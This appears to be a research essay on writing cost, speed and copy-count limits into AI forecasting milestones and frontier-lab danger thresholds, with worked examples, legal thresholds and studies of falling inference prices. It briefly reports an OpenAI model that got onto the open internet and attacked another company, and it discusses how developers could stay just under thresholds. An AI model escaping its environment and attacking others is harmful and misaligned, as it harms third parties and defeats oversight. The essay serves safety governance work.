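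For example, with Lifland's settings in December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model predicted the Automated Coder in late 2030 and the superhuman coder in about 2032. Numbers and speed account for only part of this difference of a year or more, because the superhuman coder also has to match the company's best engineer instead of its ordinary staff. A smaller example is in the forecasts for 2026, where the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone was 32 in the full model, but Lifland and colleagues chose 20 for their simple version, partly because companies can use AI for coding tasks even when it is less efficient than a human. With Kokotajlo's other estimates, that allowance brings the date forward by three and a half months.

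Other uncertainties have effects of a similar size. A programming error in the 2025 forecast, unrelated to cost, made Lifland's median about nine months too early. In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one year, while Lifland thought it would need 125 years, and this disagreement alone moved the date by 14 months. By August, their medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 and January 2030, even though they used the same definition.

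The cost clause differs from the others because a forecaster can remove its effect by giving two dates, one for when AI first has the skill at any price and one for when a company can afford the required number of copies. The time between them is how long a developer would have to prepare after the first warning. It could be several years at the long end of Lifland's interval, or zero if Jurkovic is right that the first capable systems might already be cheap.

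## Writing compute budgets and copy counts into danger thresholds

Leaving cost out of a safety threshold is riskier than leaving it out of a forecasting milestone. A forecaster can correct the date later, but a safety threshold determines when a developer has to add safeguards or hold back a model. In late 2026, the leading companies mention cost, speed or the number of copies mainly in their thresholds for automated AI research, and hardly at all in those for weapons and hacking. Legal thresholds are mostly based on training compute.

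### Thresholds for automated AI research

In version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the "automation" level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". The comparison is presumably with what the team costs now, including chips and salaries, but Google doesn't give a ratio. "Any team" could mean every team or just the one that is easiest to replace. On either reading, Google could reach the level with enough chips to do one team's work.

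The first version of the framework, from May 2024, was stricter about cost. Its highest AI research level required full automation at a fraction of the cost of human labour. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists autonomy as a risk domain in that version. The autonomy level described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. This is closer to a fleet definition than anything in version 3.1.

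Anthropic has moved in the other direction. In February 2026, it set its threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, with no mention of cost. In April, it added that the threshold is also met if its models could replace all of its researchers, including engineers, at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean no more than five times what the people cost. This second criterion remains in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was still current in early December.

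This is a kind of fleet clause, because the models have to do the work of the whole research staff. If Anthropic had 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million a year each, the AI could cost up to $5 billion a year and still qualify. Google's limit of "comparable" cost is tighter. If the price of the same AI work fell tenfold a year, it would drop to five times the human cost about eight months before it matched the human cost, so Anthropic's duties would start about eight months earlier than if its limit were the human cost. Neither company requires the chips to be available.

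The other way to meet Anthropic's threshold is for AI progress to double in pace, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If training compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9, a year at double pace brings a factor of 81. This clause doesn't require a price or copy count, because the pace already reflects the copies' combined work. But it can miss a large fleet whose work only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. In July Anthropic made clear that it would not count that case, because the pace would likely stay constant.

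OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a model is High for self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. That implies roughly as many assistants as researchers. Running that many is no longer very difficult, since OpenAI's agents were already running for 3.1 workdays per human workday by August 2026. It is still unclear whether those agents are as good as the engineer in the definition.

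OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a superhuman scientist from the narrow superhuman performance that models already have.

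| Threshold | Cost | Speed | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, automation | Comparable to the team's | Not stated | Enough for one team's work |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Not stated | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Not stated |
| Anthropic, replacing researchers | Within a factor of 5 | Not stated | Enough for all researchers' work |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Not stated | AI progress at double pace | Not stated |
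| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Not stated | An assistant per researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not stated | A generation in a fifth of the time | Not stated |

Speed in this table means the speed of AI progress, not the time one copy takes to complete a task. None of the six thresholds is as specific as the forecasters' definition of a superhuman coder, which gave numbers for speed, copies and share of compute.

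### Biological and cyber thresholds

The biological thresholds describe the attacker instead of the AI's budget. Google DeepMind's level covers help for "low to medium resourced actors", and OpenAI's covers novices with a basic technical background. Anthropic has one threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree and another for well-resourced teams trying to develop new weapons. In a footnote, it says such a team has "millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs. That budget limits what the team could spend on inference, but Anthropic doesn't state how much of it evaluators should assume the team spends on the model.

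The cyber thresholds specify even less. Google DeepMind's doesn't specify an attacker or a budget. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document it published for legal compliance, sorts cyber risk into three tiers. The middle tier covers removing bottlenecks to "scaling cyber operations" for small organisations. This partly concerns the number of operations, but OpenAI doesn't say how many or at what price. The top tier covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

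It seems right to leave copy counts out of the thresholds for most of these threats, since a few good answers or one successful break-in can be enough. The lack of a spending limit is harder to defend. A larger token limit raised AISI's estimate of the time horizon on cyber tasks about sevenfold, so two honest evaluators using different limits could disagree about the same model. Google DeepMind partly addresses this by trying to use "appropriate" inference compute in its tests, and OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

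Anthropic's early policy set aside 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities and required a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both with a more general requirement to match the effort it expects from attackers, because specific methods go out of date. The new rule adapts better to richer attackers, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has followed it unless Anthropic publishes how much effort it assumed.

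Writing a compute budget into a threshold wouldn't settle every dispute about whether a model has reached it. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model got onto the open internet and attacked another company, experts disagreed about whether it had reached the Critical cyber level. The dispute in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) is about how severe the exploited flaw has to be, not about cost. OpenAI had rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, High. It later concluded from newer results that it could not rule out Critical capability.

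### What the law counts

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Training compute is useful for a legal rule because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the total doesn't change when prices fall.

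But training compute doesn't measure how much computing a model needs to run or how many copies can run. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token of data. Suppose one developer trains a model with a trillion active weights on 3.3 trillion tokens, and another trains a model with 100 billion active weights on 33 trillion. Both use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so EU law treats them alike. But the second model needs a tenth as much computing per token, so the same chips can run about ten times as many copies of it. If its developer then spends 100 times as much inference on each task, the compute counted under the law doesn't change.

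Training compute is some evidence of how many copies the developer can run, because a company that could afford the training run usually has the chips to run the resulting model. By Karnofsky's method, 10^26 FLOP would run one copy for about 317,000 years if the copy needs 10^13 FLOP/s. Training compute is weak evidence of how many copies anyone else who obtains the model could run.

The EU can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, test results, autonomy, "scalability" and the number of registered end-users. Another criterion is impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model.

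The number of users is a poor measure of the number of copies running. If 10,000 businesses each keep one session open for two hours a day, about 830 copies run at any moment on average. *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic had approximately 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. A model that a developer used only internally would have no registered business users. The user criterion was written to measure market reach, and it does that reasonably well, but it could miss automated AI research that happens entirely inside one company.

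The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to setting numbers for inference speed and parallel copies. It asks developers to define risk tiers by capability and allows them to add other measures. It lists scalability, such as fast inference and running in parallel, as a source of risk to consider. But it doesn't set a number for either, and neither do the tiers OpenAI published to comply with it.

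Legal definitions of harm can also exclude damage done by large numbers of AI copies. OpenAI's compliance framework covers, among other harms, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". Ten thousand AI break-ins that cost $150,000 each would do $1.5 billion of damage, but they would meet the financial threshold only if a regulator treated the whole campaign as one incident.

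### What a complete clause states

"Can automate AI research" is a typical vague threshold. The table lists the seven things a fleet clause must state, with an invented value for each.

| Part | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The work and the finished product | A research project, from question to written result, that takes a competent researcher 40 hours |
| Reliability | The share of successes, who judges them, and how many tries count | Independent researchers accept 80% of first submissions |
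| Spending per task | The limit and what it covers | $2,000, including failed attempts and experiments |
| Number of copies | How many tasks are under way at once | 500 |
| Speed | The time from start to finish | 24 hours |
| Whose computers | The owner and the share available | 20% of the chips the developer owns or rents |
| Date | When the prices and the chip count apply | 1 December 2026 |

Written out, the threshold becomes:

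> A model reaches this level if its developer could use it to carry out 500 research projects at once, on 20% of the chips the developer owned or rented on 1 December 2026. Each project must be one that would take a competent researcher 40 hours. The model must finish each project within 24 hours and for no more than $2,000 at prices on that date, and independent researchers must accept at least 80% of first submissions.

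The reliability figure is easy to get wrong and needs a reason behind it. One early Anthropic threshold, for a model that could replicate on its own, required the model to succeed at least one time in ten on at least half of a set of tasks. *Responsible Scaling*, from the policy research institute IAPS, argues that such a boundary is hard to translate into risk to society. Here, the figure is 80% because the invented threat modeller expects the company to stop checking every result at that level of reliability.

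The spending limit has to include experiments, which made up most of the cost of METR's speedrun agents. The clause counts projects instead of sessions because one copy can start a thousand subagents. If it counted sessions, a developer running a single project could appear to have reached the level.

The threat modeller thinks research would become dangerously fast if the fleet did four times the work of the developer's own staff. If the developer employs 700 researchers, the fleet would have to do the work of 2,800. Each project is a week's work for one researcher, so this means 2,800 accepted projects a week, before any losses from coordination. Reviewers accept 80% of projects, so the fleet would have to finish 3,500 a week, which gives the threshold of 500 a day. Someone who thinks the danger begins at twice the staff would set the threshold at 250.

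### Three systems against one clause

Suppose the developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents, so 20,000 are available for the test, at $2 an hour each. The developer has three systems, called Ash, Birch and Cedar.

| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First submissions accepted | 84% | 93% | 84% |
| Chip-hours per project | 600 | 6,000 | 600 |
| Cost per project | $1,200 | $12,000 | $1,200 |
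| Time per project | 20 hours | 20 hours | 120 hours |
| Chips per project | 30 | 300 | 5 |
| Projects at once | 666 | 66 | 4,000 |
| Projects finished per week | 5,600 | 560 | 5,600 |
| Result | Reaches the level | Too expensive, too few | Too slow |

All three could arguably "automate AI research", and Birch is the best at it. But on 20,000 chips, Birch would produce about 520 accepted projects a week, fewer than the existing staff of 700 could. Its cost of $12,000 is twice the $6,000 in wages for a 40-hour week at $150 an hour. That is within Anthropic's factor of 5 but probably not "comparable" in Google DeepMind's sense.

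Cedar is hard to classify because it costs the same as Ash and finishes as many projects a week, but takes five days on each one. The difference matters if each project depends on the result of the last. A chain of ten would take Ash a little over 8 days, Cedar 50 days and a researcher ten weeks. If the threat modeller is worried about total labour, Cedar ought to count, and a limit on weekly output should replace the clause's separate limits on copies and speed. If the worry is that AI will run through many rounds of research before anyone can react, the speed limit should stay.

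### How such clauses fail

Ash needs 15,000 chips to run 500 projects, so a developer could avoid the threshold by limiting its research agents to 14,900 chips and running 496. The example clause already prevents this by counting what the developer *could* run. It doesn't stop the developer from renting slightly fewer chips, or from splitting the work between two models that each fall short. The clause could add up the work of all the developer's models, and a lower level with lighter duties would give the developer less reason to stay just under the threshold. The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework introduced lower levels of this kind, though not for cyberattacks.

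Honest developers can also end up close to a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI progress had accelerated by "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. With an estimate this close to 2, whether the threshold has been crossed depends more on measurement error than on any change in the danger.

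*Theft or open release.* The example clause describes one developer's computers, and a thief would have different ones. A criminal group that rented 300 chips could use Ash for only 10 projects at once. A government with a million chips could use Ash for about 33,000 projects at once, or Birch for 3,333 if it was willing to pay $12,000 for each. A model could therefore be below the level on its developer's computers and far above it on a thief's.

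Google DeepMind recognises part of this problem. It recommends very strong security for its automation level because "an actor with adequate computational resources" could use the model to develop much more powerful ones. But when it tests for AI research ability, it assumes that no other group will put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does. That may be true of companies, but a government could put in significantly more.

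The solution is to calculate the copy count separately for each actor that might run the model, using that actor's chips and spending limit. The developer's count would determine its internal safeguards, and the count for the strongest plausible thief would determine how well the developer protects the weights. Open release is harder to handle because the developer can't withdraw the weights when someone's budget grows. The count for an open model should therefore cover all the chips that anyone could use during the years people are likely to run it.

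Suppose a system needs 100 chips per project. The company uses 20% of its chips for research, which is enough to run 200 projects, so the system falls short of the danger threshold. If the company moved the chips that serve customers to research overnight, it could run 1,000 projects without buying anything or changing the model.

A clause could instead count every chip that the developer could switch within a week, whatever its current use. That would exaggerate the danger in normal times, since a company that stopped serving its customers would lose most of its income. A more moderate fix would keep the 20% share and require notice before it rises. Someone would have to monitor the share. The central logs that Anthropic plans to keep of all its critical AI development could supply the data, if an outsider could see them.

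*Warning that comes too late.* A developer that starts work on safeguards only when its system can run 500 projects at once could spend a year or more above the danger level without them. Birch has the necessary skill well before it can run that many. If the inference needed per project fell tenfold a year and the developer bought no more chips, a system like Birch would go from 66 projects at once to 500 in about 11 months.

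Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which it sets slightly earlier than its main ones so that a model doesn't cross a main threshold between two rounds of testing. A fleet clause needs an earlier warning too, and it can be calculated:

warning count = danger count ÷ (yearly growth in copies)^(years needed to prepare)

With a danger count of 500, tenfold annual growth and a year to prepare, the warning comes at 50 projects. The spending limit must also rise tenfold, from $2,000 to $20,000. Birch would pass both, and the developer would start preparing. With 18 months to prepare, the warning would come at 16 projects. This repair is weak because it relies on a forecast of growth, and estimates of how fast costs fall differ enormously.

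Thresholds based on the pace of progress can be reached even later. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires its specified pace to last "several months", and three months at that pace would amount to 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. Google DeepMind's acceleration level also requires that the speed-up has already happened. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration, which is reassuring about the past but can't show how close the next model is to that level.

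Anthropic avoids this delay by counting a doubling that it "observes or expects". It used that wording in November 2026, when it told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published a report judging that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the report was about a single model and the filing was about the company's progress. A threshold based on expectation gives more warning but is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much acceleration it expects, when, or from which models, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it had seen.

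### Testing a fleet clause

An evaluator can't easily run 500 research projects at once on somebody else's chips. It can test the clause in three smaller steps.

The first is to measure one copy at the stated limit. The evaluator gives the system a private set of week-long projects, stops each at $2,000 or 24 hours, and has independent researchers judge the first submission. Suppose Ash succeeds on 168 of 200 projects, or 84%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 89%, so the true rate could still be below 80%. If the success rate held, the evaluator would need about 320 projects to rule that out at the same confidence level, which would cost nearly $400,000 plus the reviewers' time.

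The clause can avoid much of that expense by stating how to classify a model when test results are inconclusive. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Under that rule, 200 projects are enough, because Ash would count as crossing the threshold unless it did clearly worse than 80%.

The second step is to calculate how many copies the chips could run. The evaluator divides the 20,000 available chips by the 30 that each project occupies, which gives 666. It should measure the chips per project on servers under normal load, because a copy run without batching appears to need far more hardware than it would in a fleet. The evaluator also needs to know how many chips the company has, including rented ones. Outsiders can only estimate this, so the company would have to open its contracts to inspection.

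The last step is to test whether output grows in proportion to the number of copies. The evaluator gives the same shared research programme to a small group of copies and then to a larger one, and counts the useful results that don't duplicate each other. Suppose five copies produce 4 such results a day and 50 copies produce 25. Ten times as many copies have done 6.25 times as much work, which corresponds to λ = 0.8. If the trend continued, 500 copies would produce about 156 results a day, compared with 400 if output grew in proportion. The fleet would then do the work of about 1,100 researchers, which is more than the staff of 700 but well short of the 2,800, or four times the staff, that the clause was meant to detect.

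Running 50 projects at once for a week would cost about $500,000. The trend might not hold from 50 projects to 500, since Wang and colleagues found that a single team of agents performed worse with 100 members than with 64. Running all 500 would show whether it holds and would cost about $5 million, which a company with 100,000 chips could afford. But it would also create the fleet that the threshold is meant to provide warning of, so the developer should have its safeguards in place first.

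Developers already have some of this evidence from their own work. Google DeepMind judges whether a model is near its AI research levels using both formal tests and information about how much AI is speeding up its research. Data from 30,000 working agents would probably show more about coordination losses than a week-long test of 50 agents.

The company that holds the data also decides whether it has crossed the threshold. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5. Anthropic requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report once a model passes its AI research threshold. For a fleet clause, the outside evaluator would need to see chip counts, running costs and logs of internal use before the company decided whether the threshold applied.

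## Falling prices and other obstacles to a cost-based level

If a level depends on inference cost or the number of copies, a model can reach it without any change to its weights. Suppose a fleet level requires that a developer could run 2,000 research projects at once on a fifth of its chips, and its model needs 300 chips for each project. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents in total, the developer could run 1,000 projects. If it then opens a data centre with another 3.7 million, it could run 3,466, and the same model would reach the level.

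The two sizes come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Sites this large take about two years to build, so a threat modeller could anticipate this kind of crossing.

Prices can fall without notice. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in that family, by 80% (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Luna had been on sale for only three weeks (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). A job that takes 500,000 output tokens cost about $3 before the cut and 60 cents after it. If a cost-limited level allowed $1 for that job, the cut would have brought Luna to that level overnight.

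This movement of an unchanged model between levels can be called *level drift*. It can be downward as well as upward. If a seller doubled a model's price, for example, the model could drop out of a level it had reached. It would be strange for a developer to remove safeguards for that reason.

If a danger depends on somebody being able to afford a lot of AI labour, it grows when that labour gets cheaper, and a level that ignored this would be misleading. But levels that change with prices are hard to use as a vocabulary. A January test report that puts a model below a level may be wrong by June, even if the evaluators did everything right. Two people may disagree about whether a model is "at level 3" only because they looked up its price in different months.

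### How fast prices fall

Drift matters more when prices move quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study that found prices are falling quickly. The study measures the "price of thought", the cost for an AI system to reach a given benchmark score. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, the study identifies the cheapest way to reach it with any model at different dates over the past three years.

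The price fell by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original price (0.53⁴) is left after a year, a 13-fold fall. Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), dates this rate from 2023. Rougher evidence suggests that it goes back to late 2021.

One example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for an average of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna got the same score for $0.0004 a question. Epoch AI puts the fall at 725-fold, which works out to more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

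The rate also depends on the subject and on how long ago models reached the performance level. Prices fell 16-fold to 19-fold a year on mathematics but only 7-fold to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. The price of a performance level fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when models had just reached it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer a capability can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. They add that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and that readers shouldn't treat the numbers as exact.

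Other estimates of this type vary. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. OpenAI says Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall, though this figure comes from an advertisement.

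### A much slower fall in the same market

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured the same market the way statistical agencies measure inflation and got very different answers. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and estimated each model's capability from public benchmark scores. The main study period runs from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu released the paper in August 2026 and revised its main results in November.

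| What Zhu measured | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Average posted price per token of the models on sale | Up 7% |
| Each model's own price per token, followed over time | Down 7% |
| Price per token at constant capability | Down 40% |
| Price per completed task at constant capability | No clear rise or fall |

The second row is a *matched-model* index, which compares each model's price only with its own earlier price. If a company sells one model for $10 and then brings out a better one for $10, this index records no change, because neither model's price has moved. The third row is a *hedonic* index, which adjusts for quality. It comes from fitting an equation to the posted prices:

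log(price) = α + β × capability + δ

Here β is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and δ has a separate value for each month. The change in δ between months is how far prices moved for models of the same capability. Over Zhu's period, the average log price rose by 0.07 a year, but the models on sale also improved, which at the going rate would have raised it by 0.58 a year. At constant capability, the log price therefore fell by 0.51 a year, and since e^(−0.51) is 0.60, the price fell by 40% a year.

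All of the fall therefore came from better models arriving at similar prices. It came in jumps, with half of it in February and September 2025, and there was no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026. Estimates of its size range from 29% to 59% a year, depending on how Zhu treated errors in the capability estimates and which benchmarks were included.

The result for completed tasks is the weakest. Three versions of that index gave yearly changes of +36%, +120% and −38%, and every margin of error included zero. The first version of Zhu's paper claimed a result for tasks, but the revision withdraws it. The data can't settle whether the price of finished work has stopped falling.

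### Why the estimates differ

A 40% annual fall is a 1.7-fold drop, far less than 13-fold. Much of the gap probably arises because Zhu's main index tracks the price per token, while Epoch AI tracks the price per answer. If a new model needs a fifth as many tokens for the same answer, at the same price per token, Epoch AI's price falls fivefold and Zhu's doesn't change. In the GPQA example, $0.0004 buys at most 330 output tokens from Luna at its reduced price, so Luna answered PhD-level questions in a paragraph or two.

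Zhu's index for completed tasks should capture savings like this, but its data on them are poor. The token counts come from one set of measurements in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The index also covers only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest choice in Epoch AI's data. Zhu says the index can't test Epoch AI's result.

Epoch AI also follows only the cheapest option, while Zhu includes models that few cost-conscious buyers would choose. This difference matters less than one might expect, because Zhu also tried following the cheapest model above a fixed capability threshold. The price per token still fell by only 37% a year with a lower threshold and 57% a year, or about 2.3-fold, with a higher one.

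The periods differ too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price of input tokens at about $30 per million in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026, a nearly fourfold fall each year without adjusting for quality. Zhu's average price rose slightly from January 2025. The samples differ, but together they suggest that much of the fall in token prices happened before Zhu's data begin.

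Something like Epoch AI's measure is the right one for estimating when any AI system will do a job for $1,000, since attackers and companies can switch to whatever is cheapest. The matched-model index is better for estimating how soon falling prices will bring a single unchanged model within a cost limit. That index falls slowly, by 7% a year, and Luna's 80% price cut was unusual. Most changes in which models reach a cost-limited level would therefore come from new models, which evaluators will presumably test anyway.

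Even if its list price stays the same, a model can later reach a fleet level (one that requires a certain number of copies) because the number of chips keeps growing. Emberson found that the world's stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If its own stock grew at that rate, a developer that could run only a tenth of the required copies would be able to run all of them in just under two years, without changing the model.

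### How much warning a high price gives

Suppose an AI system can do a dangerous job for $100,000, and the people a threat modeller worries about can pay $1,000. The price is 100 times too high. The time until they can afford it follows from the formula used earlier for forecasting dates:

years of warning = log(how many times too expensive) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

At 13-fold a year this is log 100 ÷ log 13, or about 1.8 years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

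| Rate | Yearly fall | 10 times too expensive | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, newly reached performance | 75-fold | 0.5 years | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Epoch AI, average | 13-fold | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Zhu, fastest estimate | 2.4-fold | 2.6 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Zhu, main estimate | 1.7-fold | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
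| Better chips alone | 1.5-fold | 5.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 |

Zhu's rates apply only if the job keeps needing the same number of tokens, and Zhu warns against using them as a forecast. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that computing performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. It shows roughly what would happen if an owner kept buying newer chips but nobody improved the model or its software. The gap between that row and the 13-fold row shows how little of the fall in price comes from hardware.

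It would be a mistake to plan around nine years of warning on this evidence.

 The slow rates describe the price of tokens, and what an attacker buys is finished work.

The warning also starts later than the formula implies if nobody tests the system with a large enough budget. An evaluator who stops each attempt at $10,000 would not see the system complete the $100,000 job until its price had fallen tenfold. If the price falls 13-fold a year, that leaves about 11 of the original 21 months of warning.

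### Why the newest abilities may not follow the average

A developer mostly worries about abilities that have just appeared, and Epoch AI's data suggest that these get cheaper faster than average. If the annual price drop slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, prices would fall a hundredfold in about 16 months.

There are also reasons to expect prices to fall more slowly. Epoch AI's benchmarks consist of short problems with definite answers, while a dangerous ability might involve weeks of work that is hard to check. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary argued that the price of finished work includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and expected that price to fall much more slowly. This is plausible for a company that needs reliable results, but less reassuring about a criminal, who may not need anyone's approval.

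Small models may also do better on old benchmarks than on real work. A model trained on the questions, or close copies of them, can get a high score at a low price without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Zhu found patterns consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested. If this is common, the price of the ability has fallen less than benchmark results suggest.

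Prices at the top of the market don't fall with the rest. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and its mid-range model, Terra, by 20%, but left the price of Sol, its strongest model at the time, unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on hard benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. So 1.8 years is a reasonable first guess for how long a hundredfold cost gap takes to close, but a developer that needs two years to prepare shouldn't rely on having that long.

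### Price and cost

A seller can change the price of a token without becoming any more efficient. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), published the day before the price cuts, describes how Sol helped rewrite the low-level software that runs the models, which reduced the cost of serving them by 20%. Better speculative decoding made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together, these would lower costs by about 30%, far short of Luna's 80% price cut. OpenAI says that spreading work more evenly across its chips also reduced costs "dramatically", but gives no figure. Axios mentions competition from cheaper Chinese models as another possible reason for the cuts.

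Outsiders can't tell how much of the cut came out of OpenAI's profit margin. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that AI companies have been selling at a loss and using investors' money to cover it, so part of the fall in prices is a subsidy. If the subsidies ended, a level based on prices would move back up, even though the models were no harder to run.

List prices can also be too high, because large customers negotiate discounts that they rarely disclose. Zhu found one model on sale at three different prices at its release. The cost of the chips also depends on who owns them. By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a dollar bought about 2.5 times as much computing performance in Google's TPU v6e as in Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google gets its chips at close to the cost of making them, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin. The same model could therefore be within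 a spending limit for Google and over it for a company that buys from Nvidia.

The right cost figure depends on the threat. For automated research inside an AI company, it is the company's own cost of running the model. For a customer who misuses the model, it is the price after discounts, and for someone who steals the model, it is the cost of renting chips. Developers publish list prices but keep their running costs secret, so the figure needed for automated research is the hardest to get. An outside evaluator can estimate it from the model's likely size, but can measure it directly only if the weights are public or the developer cooperates.

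### When money can't buy copies

A price is useful only if the seller has capacity available at that price. Stewart reports an estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year, while demand is growing about 10-fold. OpenAI also says demand is growing faster than its capacity, and Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both adjusted their limits on customer use.

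Suppose a level requires that a company could run 10,000 copies for a month, and the company can afford this at list prices. If its supplier allows only 500 copies at a time, the company still can't run 10,000. It could offer to pay more, but then the copies would cost more than list prices indicate.

*Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the founder of SemiAnalysis, sets out the argument that Anthropic and OpenAI will soon control most of the world's usable computing power because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. If so, a shortage would keep most companies and criminals from running large fleets of AI copies but do little to limit those two developers. A threat modeller who looked only at prices would overestimate the danger from most companies and criminals and might miss the danger from the developers.

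### Budgets and wages

One model can also reach the same level at different times for people with different budgets. To illustrate with invented budgets, if a job costs $1 million today and the price falls 13-fold a year, someone with $1 million can afford it now, and someone with $77,000 can afford it in about a year.

| Who pays | Budget for the job | When they can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| A government | $1 million | Now |
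| A company | $100,000 | In 11 months |
| A criminal group | $10,000 | In 1.8 years |
| An amateur | $100 | In 3.6 years |

A level with a single spending limit can match only one of these rows. Their order is more reliable than the dates, but it can also change, since a criminal group that expects a $5 million ransom might find a way to pay $1 million.

Some definitions avoid choosing a budget by comparing the AI with a human worker, as Google DeepMind and Anthropic do in their thresholds for AI research. But wages also change, and AI itself may change them. Suppose an engineer costs $150 an hour and an AI system does the same work for $600. Under a limit of five times the human cost, or $750, the system qualifies. If competition from cheaper AI tools then pushed engineers' pay down to $100, the limit would fall to $500 and the system would no longer qualify, even though AI had become more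 disruptive.

Wages might instead rise if AI did most of the coding and companies badly needed people to review it. An unchanged AI system would then pass because human labor had become more expensive. The hours needed for a task can also change. A task that took an engineer 40 hours in 2024 may take 10 with AI help, so a definition has to specify whether the human in the comparison is allowed to use AI. If not, evaluators may eventually have trouble finding engineers who still work without it.

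### Ways to limit drift

The simplest way to handle falling prices is to date the cost limit. If the limit is "$2,000 at December 2026 prices", later price changes don't affect whether a model met it. Economists use constant dollars to compare incomes for the same reason. A definition can also fix a wage, for example at $150 an hour. Fixed prices keep old test reports interpretable, but the level gradually stops describing the present. A model that was too expensive at 2026 prices will still be recorded as a failure in 2028, when a student may be able to afford to run it.

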